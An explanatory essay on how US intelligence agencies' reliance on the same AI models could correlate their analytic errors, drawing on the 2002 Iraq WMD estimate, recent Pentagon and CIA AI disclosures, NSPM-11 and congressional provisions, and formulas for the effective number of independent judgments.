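# Shared AI models and independent judgment across intelligence agencies

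## Why several agencies analyze the same question, and what a shared model changes

The United States has more than a dozen intelligence agencies, and several of them study the same questions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) writes mainly for the White House, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) for the Secretary of Defense, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) for the Secretary of State. Analysts at all three may therefore study the same foreign weapons program. Smaller offices, such as the Department of Energy's intelligence arm, add technical specialists. Some of this overlap exists because each department wants its own analysts, but the overlap also lets one agency catch another's mistakes.

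In competitive analysis, two or more agencies or teams judge the same question separately, so that differences between their answers expose mistakes. This has two purposes. One is to improve the answer, since an analyst who has to face a rival's argument may find the flaw in their own. The other is to show readers where the answer is uncertain, which matters even when nobody changes their mind. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, gave both reasons in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), saying that competing analyses encourage people to consider other views and bring those views to policymakers.

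Agencies could lose this protection without any merger or order from above. If their analysts draft and check their work with the same artificial intelligence (AI) model, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right. Most of the public record on how agencies check one another is American, and its lessons may not fully apply to other governments, which have their own arrangements.

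### How American agencies write a joint estimate

The most formal joint product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), called it the community's most authoritative written judgment on a national security issue. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, manages the production of each estimate. One of its officers writes terms of reference, which list the questions to answer. A council officer, an agency analyst or an outside expert then writes a draft, and specialists in each agency comment on it.

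Agency representatives next meet to settle the text, going through it line by line and attaching a level of confidence to each key judgment, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. The heads of the agencies then review the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes much the same sequence since the Director of National Intelligence took over the process from the head of the CIA.

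An agency that disagrees with the majority judgment can record a dissent. According to an older CIA account of the process, any member of the community may dissent from all or part of an estimate, and the U.S. Code requires the National Intelligence Council to include agencies' alternative views. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also expects analysts to explain the uncertainty in their major judgments and to analyze alternatives.

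Coordination of this kind is weaker than competitive analysis because all the participants start from the same draft. A representative who arrives without a separate view can correct the wording but has little basis for challenging the conclusion, so each agency has to do its own independent analysis before coordination begins.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorize war, several senators asked for an estimate on Iraq's weapons. An estimate typically takes three to six months, but this one took less than three weeks. Council officers assembled a draft largely from existing papers, sent it out on September 23, held an all-day coordination meeting on September 25 and got the agency heads' approval on October 1. They skipped the usual panel of outside experts. The council's vice chairman later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence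 that a panel would have been "an amen chorus," because nobody outside held different views.

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), most agencies judged that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear weapons program, meaning that it was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. Their chief evidence was Iraq's effort to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA and DIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that bombs require. The Energy Department disagreed and thought the tubes were more likely to become the bodies of small rockets. INR dissented on both the tubes and the nuclear program as a whole, writing that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case."

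The positions below are based on the WMD Commission's account. The last row gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Yes | Probably not |
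| INR | At most a limited effort | Probably not |
| Postwar finding | No, the program ended in 1991 | No evidence of it; rockets were the best explanation |

Energy objected on engineering grounds. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in an 81-millimeter rocket in 1996. Energy had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. Centrifuges made from the tubes would also have performed so poorly that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce one bomb a year. Energy thought a country was highly unlikely to choose that route.

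To assess whether the tubes were for rockets, the CIA relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Defense Department's experts on conventional weapons, who called rocket use "highly unlikely." The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. When a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA declined because it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

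The Department of Energy caught the error. The WMD Commission stressed that the tubes posed a largely technical question whose critical facts analysts knew or could have found out. The evidence was mostly available to every agency, but Energy's analysts had different training and analyzed it differently.

The majority did not change its position. Analysts started from the premise that Iraq was hiding weapons programs, as it had before 1991. They read Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets as a "cover story," and so treated evidence against their theory as support for it. The CIA also ran its own tests on the tubes without inviting Energy. One of its analysts explained to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

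The dissents did somewhat better at showing readers that the answer was uncertain, since both appeared in the key judgments. But the phrase "most agencies" hid two facts readers needed, that Energy, in the minority on the tubes question, had the nuclear expertise, and that Energy and the CIA agreed about the nuclear program for incompatible reasons. The CIA and DIA would not have reached their conclusion without the tubes. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence and relied on other purchases and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, the most prominent of which came from forged documents.

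Energy's position had another weakness. One of its analysts conceded to the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. The commission found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but it did describe an environment that discouraged skepticism about the conventional wisdom, according to the Arms Control Association's account of the findings. Separate offices can therefore reach the same conclusion for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

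There were also fewer separate analyses than agencies. The agencies split four to two on the tubes, but the CIA drew confidence from the ground intelligence center, and INR said it accepted the judgment of Energy's technical experts, though it added some reasons of its own.

The dissenters were only partly right. INR still thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities. The commission judged the dissents "at least somewhat closer to the truth" and allowed that reasonable people could differ about how significant they were.

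### Where the agencies failed together

The agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that no agency had dissented significantly. INR, which had disputed the nuclear judgment in the same document, accepted this one.

The agencies were confident mainly because of a single informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had described mobile factories for biological agents. DIA's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. A foreign intelligence service handled him and would not give the United States direct access. Three other informants, with one report each, seemed to confirm his story. One of them recanted in 2003. Another was a known fabricator. DIA had issued a warning about him in May 2002, but nobody had recalled his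 report, and the estimate included it. In May 2004, the CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting as fabricated.

An INR analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball, the only conclusion left would have been that Iraq had a motive to build mobile factories and was trying to buy components. That is much weaker than the judgment INR let stand. The error also spread to analysis of chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them back.

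Agreement among allied governments about Iraq was weaker evidence than their number suggested. Western services shared reports, and sometimes analysis, without identifying the source. When several services unknowingly rely on the same informant and then exchange conclusions, they appear to confirm one another. The commission called this false corroboration and gave the sharing as one reason Western services had seemed unanimous.

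The intelligence community had formal methods for challenging its assessments, similar to the Team B exercise of the 1970s and Israel's devil's-advocate unit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that anyone had used them to question whether Iraq had active WMD programs. The WMD Commission concluded that the problem in the Iraq case was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing," whereas after the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics had blamed agencies for failing to pool what they knew.

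The estimate suggests, as a rough rule, that having separate agencies helps when their sources or reasoning differ. It helped on the tubes, where one agency reasoned differently from the rest, but did almost nothing on biological weapons, where all of them depended on the same informant and held the same assumptions.

### What a shared model would change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they can then summarize reports, translate, draft assessments or look for flaws in an argument. American agencies already use them for some of this work. Only a few companies build frontier models, so two agencies that choose separately can easily end up with the same one.

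Whether that matters depends on error correlation, which measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose two analysts each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation is 0 and they should both be wrong on about 4 questions, a fifth of the 20 that each gets wrong. Comparing their answers then exposes the other 16 of each analyst's mistakes. If they always err together, the correlation is 1 and the comparison exposes none. At a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong on 12 questions, and the comparison exposes 8 of each analyst's mistakes. The analysts are equally accurate in all three cases, but comparing their answers exposes fewer mistakes as the correlation rises.

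Comparing two agencies' answers can reveal an error even when both are wrong. If they give different wrong dates for a missile test, a reader can see that at least one must be mistaken. A shared wrong answer is more damaging because there is no mismatch to notice. When both agencies are wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tubes were for centrifuges, they always give the same wrong answer.

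Analytic monoculture occurs when nominally separate agencies depend on the same model, so their analysis tends to be wrong in the same places. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Agencies can keep separate buildings, budgets and dissent rights while this happens, so an outsider couldn't detect it by counting agencies.

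A shared model poses a harder problem than an informant like Curveball. His reports concerned one subject, and the CIA could recall them once it stopped believing him. A model may contribute to work on many subjects, and its influence on a particular paragraph may leave no trace. Curveball corrupted the evidence, whereas a model that drafts and checks can shape the reasoning about the evidence. Energy and INR differed from the majority on the tubes in their reasoning, so a shared model could weaken the part of the system that worked in 2002.

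A shared model that makes each agency more accurate could be worth some loss of independence. The ground intelligence center went wrong partly because its analysts had not seen what the Department of Energy had already written, and a common tool that searched every agency's papers might have shown them that work. Two decades ago, the WMD Commission wanted a shared network and compatible tools for all analysts, but it also warned against the "homogenization of different viewpoints."

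The worry about shared models is a hypothesis, and it depends on a chain of four links:

1. **Agencies share a model.** They use it for work that shapes judgments, possibly inside products with different names. Contracts alone cannot settle this, because an agency may buy a model and use it only for translation.
2. **The model errs.** It has to be wrong on a question the agencies care about, and wrong in the same way when different analysts put the question in their own words and supply their own documents. If the answers vary, comparing them may still reveal the problem.
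3. **Analysts adopt the error.** Someone who has already formed a view, or who goes back to the original reporting, may reject what the model produced.
4. **No independent check remains.** A laboratory test, an inspector on the ground, an agency that worked without the model or a model that fails in different places could each still expose the mistake.

Each link has to be tested separately, because the harm occurs only if every link holds, and evidence for one link is weak evidence for the next. For example, five agencies could use the same model without their analysts deferring to it.

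The test for the fourth link should also cover both whether a check exists and how analysts respond to it. In late 2002, before the war, international inspectors returned to Iraq, examined the question of the tubes and concluded that they were for rockets. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA dismissed this independent check, saying that Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

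## Finding out which agencies depend on the same model

Product names and contracts are poor evidence of whether two agencies share a model. An agency may put its own name on a commercial model, use one through a contractor's software, or pay for licenses that hardly anyone uses. To identify shared models, an assessor has to trace finished analysis back through the software that helped produce it.

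An assessor can begin with a question that two agencies have both answered, such as whether a country is preparing a missile test. For each agency's paper on it, the assessor lists the tasks that involved AI, which might include searching for reports, translating them, drafting the paper and checking the draft. An agency may use different models for different tasks, so the assessor compares the two agencies task by task across five layers: the model's weights, the base model it was built from, the contractor's platform, the documents the software retrieves, and the prompts and automated checks.

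### The five layers

Two agencies are running the same model if they run the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, even if they call the model by different names. If both hold the files, their engineers can compute a hash of each file, a short code that is the same for identical files, and compare the codes without handing over the model. Matching codes show that the agencies have the same model. Compressing or lightly retraining a model also changes its code, so a mismatch is very weak evidence that the models are unrelated. If a company hosts the model, the agency should obtain the exact version and the dates of use, since companies can replace a version without changing the product's name.

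Agencies may instead start from the same base model and tune it differently. Tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's style and vocabulary while leaving most of its earlier training in place. A model tuned on diplomatic cables and one tuned on military reports could write differently and still make the same mistake about a country's chemical industry. The assessor should therefore ask where each model came from, including whether its developer trained it on the outputs of another company's model.

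A contractor's platform connects models to an agency's files and can introduce mistakes. If two agencies use a platform that drops footnotes when loading documents, analysts at both lose the same warning about an unreliable source, even if their models come from different developers. Some platforms also route requests to different models according to cost or difficulty, so the assessor needs the platform's logs as well as its list of available models to find out which model handled each request.

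Many AI products search a collection of reports and add the results to the model's input. Two unrelated models that receive the same fabricated report may both repeat it, much as separate agencies repeated Curveball's fabrications. If both agencies' software retrieved 40 documents and the two sets share 30, the overlap is 75%. The assessor should also count the original sources, because 20 reports may come from one informant.

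Agencies can copy prompts, the written instructions that users or software give a model, from one another or receive them from a contractor. Some prompts run automated tradecraft checks, which compare a draft with analytic standards such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. American agencies already share those standards, which does little harm while different people apply them. But an automated check relies on the model to judge whether an alternative explanation is plausible enough to mention. If the same model wrote the draft, it may well approve its own mistake.

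Two products with different names can match at every layer. In this invented example, Agency A calls its product Compass and Agency B calls its product Lantern:

| Layer | Agency A: Compass | Agency B: Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Drafts with Model X, version 4, on its own servers | Drafts with Model X, version 4, through a cloud company |
| Base model | Summarizes with a copy of Model X tuned on diplomatic cables | Summarizes with a copy of Model X tuned on military reports |
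| Platform | A contractor's software | The same software, bought from a reseller |
| Documents | A shared library of intelligence reports | The same library and a small archive of its own |
| Prompts and checks | The contractor's standard checklist | The same checklist under new headings |

These agencies could have come to share a model without anyone deciding that they should. Their contracts name different companies, and each purchase could have been sensible. Few contractors can install frontier models on classified networks, and agencies deliberately share intelligence reports.

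For each layer, the assessor should record "same," "different" or "unknown," and never count "unknown" as "different." Adding up the matches would be misleading, because their importance depends on the question. Shared documents matter most for a judgment that rests on one informant. Shared weights matter more when agencies have the same evidence and it is hard to interpret, as with the aluminum tubes. The assessor can then rerun the work with the same documents and a different model. If the conclusion changes much more than it does between repeated runs of the original model, the choice of model mattered.

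### What the CIA has disclosed

In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis described plans to put AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms. Ellis said they would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards," but would not do analysts' thinking for them. He also expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*.

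These tasks are close to the center of analysis. Key judgments are the conclusions that readers of an estimate see first, and a model that proposes their wording can influence an analyst who has not yet settled on a view. The comparison with tradecraft standards is an automated check like those described above. The CIA could use separate models for drafting and checking, but it is unclear from Ellis's published remarks whether it will.

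Ellis also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Those projects could run on one model or on dozens. The AI-generated report shows that the CIA has used AI for more than search and translation, but Defense One did not name the model or say how much analysts changed the text. Neither disclosure is evidence that the CIA shares a drafting model with another agency.

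There is some public evidence about other layers. CIA and ODNI analysts use the same unclassified system to examine open-source intelligence (information from public sources), according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, which relied on reporting by Nextgov. They may therefore see many of the same documents. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reported that the CIA also plans to use a $1 billion Amazon incentive program that helps intelligence agencies move to the cloud. Sharing a cloud provider is by itself weak evidence of sharing a model, because agencies can run different models on the same company's computers.

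### The Pentagon's reliance on one model

The clearest public admission of dependence comes from the Pentagon. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model," which came from Anthropic. Michael had explained in May that switching was difficult because installing a model on classified systems takes a lot of work, and he could not simply turn on a few others. A department can therefore come to depend on the first model it installs, even if it never chose to have only one.

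The Pentagon began to diversify after a dispute over how it could use Claude. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

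The Pentagon relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then weighing its options.

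By September 10, about 90% of the work on the Pentagon's classified systems had moved from Anthropic to other models, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. That figure doesn't show how evenly the work is now spread. If most of it went to a single model, the Pentagon would have replaced one shared model with another.

Maven, a military intelligence and targeting platform built by the contractor Palantir, has changed models, and its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Maven kept its name, so an assessor who looked only at product names would have missed the change. The switch changed the model weights, but the new models may still receive much the same data through the same Palantir software.

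Counting suppliers can also mislead. In May, the Pentagon had recent agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. Some of these companies sell computing or chips and also distribute models that others built. If one office buys from Microsoft and another from OpenAI, both could end up with an OpenAI model.

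Michael's admission is strong evidence that the Pentagon concentrated its classified work on one model, but weaker evidence about intelligence assessments. Although DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency all belong to the Pentagon, Michael did not say which of their analysts had used Claude or whether they used it to reach judgments.

Officials have described more everyday use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared platform for unclassified work. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once." If many managers made that rule and their staff chose the same model, that model would become a common check on work from many offices. Another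 official pays for Claude and uses it at home, where 20 minutes of work can replace four hours on government systems. The official did not say whether this was government work, but an assessor should ask about personal accounts too, since agency contracts would not reveal them.

### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 even though its parent department had declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Parts of the agency later lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a person familiar with the matter said earlier versions might remain available under previous arrangements.

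A map of which agencies depend on which models would therefore need more detail than a single entry such as "NSA: Mythos". Different teams may have had different versions, and some may have had none. The reported uses also mostly involved finding weaknesses in software. The NSA's red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks to test their security, had access through an Anthropic program for cyber defenders. An analyst could lose Mythos for that work without affecting how the agency writes intelligence reports.

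A senior NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a leading role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies. Access for testing could help the agency compare how models fail, but an assessor could not learn from it which model an NSA analyst uses for a particular judgment.

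### Supply dependence and error dependence

Officials have mostly explained diversification as protection against losing a model or being left with an inferior one. Michael asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier." Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. Both were describing supply dependence, or how much an agency would suffer if a supplier withdrew, failed or fell behind.

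Error dependence is the extent to which agencies' judgments go wrong together because they rely on the same model or on models with similar faults. Agencies can reduce supply dependence without reducing error dependence. Suppose two agencies both use Model X every day and keep Model Y as a backup. Either could switch to Y if it lost X, but while X is working, both are exposed to X's mistakes. If one agency used only X and the other only Y, each would be more dependent on its supplier, but their mistakes might differ more.

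Choosing the best model for each task doesn't prevent agencies from depending on the same one either. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive quoted by Washington Technology, said that the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers, and expected different models to suit different tasks, such as writing code or managing supplies. That could produce variety across the department, but if every agency uses the best drafting model, the same model will still draft different agencies' assessments of the same missile program.

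Agencies may also end up using the same model if they all switch whenever a new one takes the lead. Michael observed that the leader changes every month, or perhaps every week. Each agency would then have had several suppliers over a year, but on any given day they could all be using the same one.

Access to several models is still useful, because an agency can't compare models it doesn't have. But the comparison only helps if the agency uses the models separately on the same question and they make different mistakes. Models from different developers may make the same mistakes.

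### What the presidential memorandum requires

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI in national security. In it, he accused previous administrations of having "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors." Section 4(a) gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence arms 120 days to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors." The stated aim was to give national security staff models as capable as those available to the public.

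Every agency could comply with section 4(a) by buying the same four models and using the same one for analysis. The section has no rule about which agency should use which model, or about comparing their mistakes. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, also read the provision as being about supply. He wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, coauthored with Horowitz, that bringing in several rivals keeps any one company from becoming a choke point.

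Other parts of the memorandum encourage sharing. Section 2(b) favors "diverse suppliers," but it also allows agencies to customize AI or build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. It adds that "such technologies" should be available across the national security agencies where possible. In context, that phrase most naturally refers to the customized and in-house tools, so the section does not require agencies to share every commercial model. Section 4(f) goes further by giving intelligence and defense leaders the same 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models for tasks their agencies have in common.

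Agencies can buy from many companies and still share the results, which may be the only way a small office such as INR can obtain a well-tested tool. But doing both gives every agency the same options, and the effect on whether they make the same errors depends on what each one picks. If staff accept a common default, the exchanges could spread one tuned model, along with its data, to agencies that previously worked apart.

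The memorandum could also leave agencies with fewer models to compare. Section 3(b) directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including the policy that no company should be able to disable a system the government depends on. Waivers can last up to a year.

The memorandum's testing provisions concern one system at a time. It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, and section 5(f) calls for standard testing methods. Two models could both pass such tests and still fail on the same questions.

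### What Congress has asked for

Congress had already combined competition and sharing in section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). The intelligence community's chief information officer must identify commonly used AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little modification. For those systems, each agency must adopt a policy to promote sharing code, models and model weights, whether it built or bought them. Section 6602 is more specific than NSPM-11 about sharing the models themselves, but it requires this only where sharing is practical and consistent with protecting intelligence sources.

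Section 6602 also provides for standard contract terms that would make suppliers easier to replace by encouraging competition and products that work together. Each agency head must separately track how well the agency's AI performs, but no one can tell from separate scores whether a model failed two agencies on the same questions.

Neither chamber's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 fills this gap in its published provisions. Section 706 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) comes closest. It would require AI outputs to carry labels that identify the model and the task, and that stay attached as the material moves between agencies. An assessor could use these labels to build much of the map described above. But the requirement covers only intelligence that could inform lethal targeting, so it would miss most estimates of foreign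 weapons programs or political intentions.

For other intelligence, section 703 would have AI officers study whether agencies should mark AI-generated material. It would also give preference to technical standards that several model providers support, which would also help agencies change suppliers. Section 702 would have the National Intelligence Council examine how frontier models could cause errors, but only errors that affect targeting. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which explains the bill, describes no duty for agencies to use different models. Section 603 would write the existing analytic standards into law, so automated checks would have a common text to apply.

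The House Intelligence Committee's (2026) public summary has a similar emphasis. It lists a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, significantly more money for frontier models, less duplication in open-source intelligence, and an evaluation of shared services. These steps could save money and help analysts find each other's work, but they could also increase overlap in the platforms and documents agencies use. The summary includes no measure on model diversity. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

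### What remains secret

The public record doesn't show which model each agency uses to draft and check its assessments. There is no public comparison of the CIA, DIA and INR at any of the five layers. The disclosures above, all of them American, can't fill that gap because they concern different tasks, networks and dates. They show that people inside the Pentagon have relied heavily on one model, but it is unknown whether several agencies have relied on the same model for the same judgment.

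Some of the missing information may exist in classified form. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the Senate bill would require regular classified reports to Congress on new uses of AI, including the software involved. It is also uncertain who could compile all of the information. The intelligence community had a chief AI officer during the Biden administration, but in July 2026 it was unclear whether anyone still held the role, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

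The inventory under section 6602, due by December 18, 2026, should identify the systems that several agencies already use. It would be a useful starting point for an assessor with access to it, though the law does not require officials to publish it. The assessor would still need to add the tasks, documents and prompts behind particular judgments, because a list of shared systems does not show which conclusions they influenced.

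## Calculating what agreement is worth when agencies share a model

An assessor who knows that several agencies depend on the same model can then estimate how much their agreement is worth. If five agencies reach the same conclusion, their agreement could be worth five separate judgments or little more than one. The effective number of judgments measures this as the number of fully independent judgments that a correlated group is worth.

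### The effective number of judgments

Suppose N agencies each estimate how many missiles a country has, and a reader averages their estimates. The agencies are equally accurate and don't tend to guess too high or too low, so each estimate's error has the same variance, or average squared size, σ². The correlation between any two agencies' errors is ρ.

When the reader adds up the estimates, the N separate errors contribute σ² each. Each agency's error also moves with those of the other N − 1 agencies, which contributes another N(N − 1)ρσ². Averaging divides the total by N², so:

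variance of the average = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) uses this kind of comparison to show that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on that number is often remarkably low. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N gives 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). Adding agencies shrinks (1 − ρ)/N, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. The limit exists because averaging cancels the errors that differ between agencies but not the errors they share.

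| Error correlation (ρ) | Five agencies are worth | Eighteen agencies are worth | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.95 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five agencies to eighteen, about as many as the United States has, adds only 0.14 of an independent judgment. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgments are needed to reach a given effective number. At 0.6, six agencies would be worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of agencies would be worth two.

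If some pairs of agencies are more correlated than others, the assessor can use the average correlation over all pairs, but may then miss a simple remedy. Suppose three of five agencies always repeat one model, and the other two work without it and make errors unrelated to the model's or to each other's. The average correlation is 0.3, so the five agencies are worth 2.27 independent judgments. An assessor who noticed the repetition could count the three agencies as one and have three independent judgments.

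The correlation has to be between errors, because agencies' answers can be correlated just because both are often right. If two agencies are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to half of the questions is "yes," their answers have a correlation of 0.36 even when their errors are unrelated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the correlation separately among items with the same true answer.

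The result also depends on which questions and models the assessor includes, and on how much agreement they expect from unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared after allowing for some questions being harder than others. A reader should still discount agreement on a question hard enough to fool everyone, but changing models may not help if the question's difficulty caused the agreement.

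Agencies were never fully independent. Analysts who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they have the same evidence, concepts and methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) proved that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. More jurors help interpret the evidence but cannot correct it. For example, a sixth agency reading Curveball's reports on Iraq's biological weapons would have added little.

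An assessor should therefore compare the error correlation under a shared model with the correlation that existed before it. If five agencies already had an error correlation of 0.3, and a shared model raised it to 0.6, their effective number would fall from 2.27 to 1.47. That loss is serious, but much smaller than a fall from five to 1.47. The 0.6 is only illustrative, although Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula to value nine real models at about two votes.

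### Five agencies and a yes-or-no question

Intelligence questions often have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a country is preparing a missile test. Suppose five agencies all answer "yes" to such a question. Each agency is wrong 20% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the reader considered both answers equally likely before hearing from the agencies.

Each of five agencies says "yes" 80% of the time when the true answer is yes and 20% of the time when it is no. One agency's "yes" is therefore four times as likely when the true answer is yes, so it multiplies the reader's odds of yes by 4. If the agencies are independent, five "yes" answers multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. If all five repeat one model that is wrong 20% of the time, the other four answers add nothing and the factor stays at 4.

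In an intermediate case, all five repeat the model on 60% of questions and judge independently on the rest. The reader can't tell which kind of question this is. The chance that all five say "yes" is then:

- if the answer is yes: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8⁵ = 0.611
- if the answer is no: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2⁵ = 0.120

Dividing one by the other gives a factor of about 5, so the agencies' agreement is barely stronger evidence than one agency's answer, even though they judge independently on 40% of questions.

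| How the five agencies judge | Factor for a unanimous "yes" | Probability, from even odds | Probability, from a 10% starting chance | Chance that all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.03% |
| All repeat the model 60% of the time | 5.1 | 84% | 36% | 12% |
| All always repeat the model | 4 | 80% | 31% | 20% |

The 10% column matters because agencies often have to warn of unlikely events. If a reader thought a missile test had a 10% chance, agreement among five independent agencies could make the reader almost certain of it, but if the five often repeated one model, the reader would still think the test less likely than not. The last column gives what Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, call conjunctive error, the chance that every model fails on the same case.

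In the intermediate case, any two agencies have an error correlation of exactly 0.6, so the five agencies count as 1.47 independent judgments under the formula. This effective number describes the accuracy of an average, so the effect of a unanimous vote has to be calculated separately. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds by 5.1, whereas raising 4 to the power of 1.47 would wrongly give 7.7.

Adding agencies can make unanimity less convincing. In the intermediate case, the factor is 5.6 when three agencies agree, 5.1 when five do and 4.1 when eighteen do. Eighteen agencies judging independently would rarely all agree, so when eighteen do, the most likely explanation is that they are repeating the model's answer.

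Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a stronger version of this effect in police lineups in *Too good to be true*. They assumed that 1% of lineups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond a certain point each extra witness lowered it. They relate this to an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge had condemned him. The effect is weaker for the agencies because the model they repeat is still right 80% of the time.

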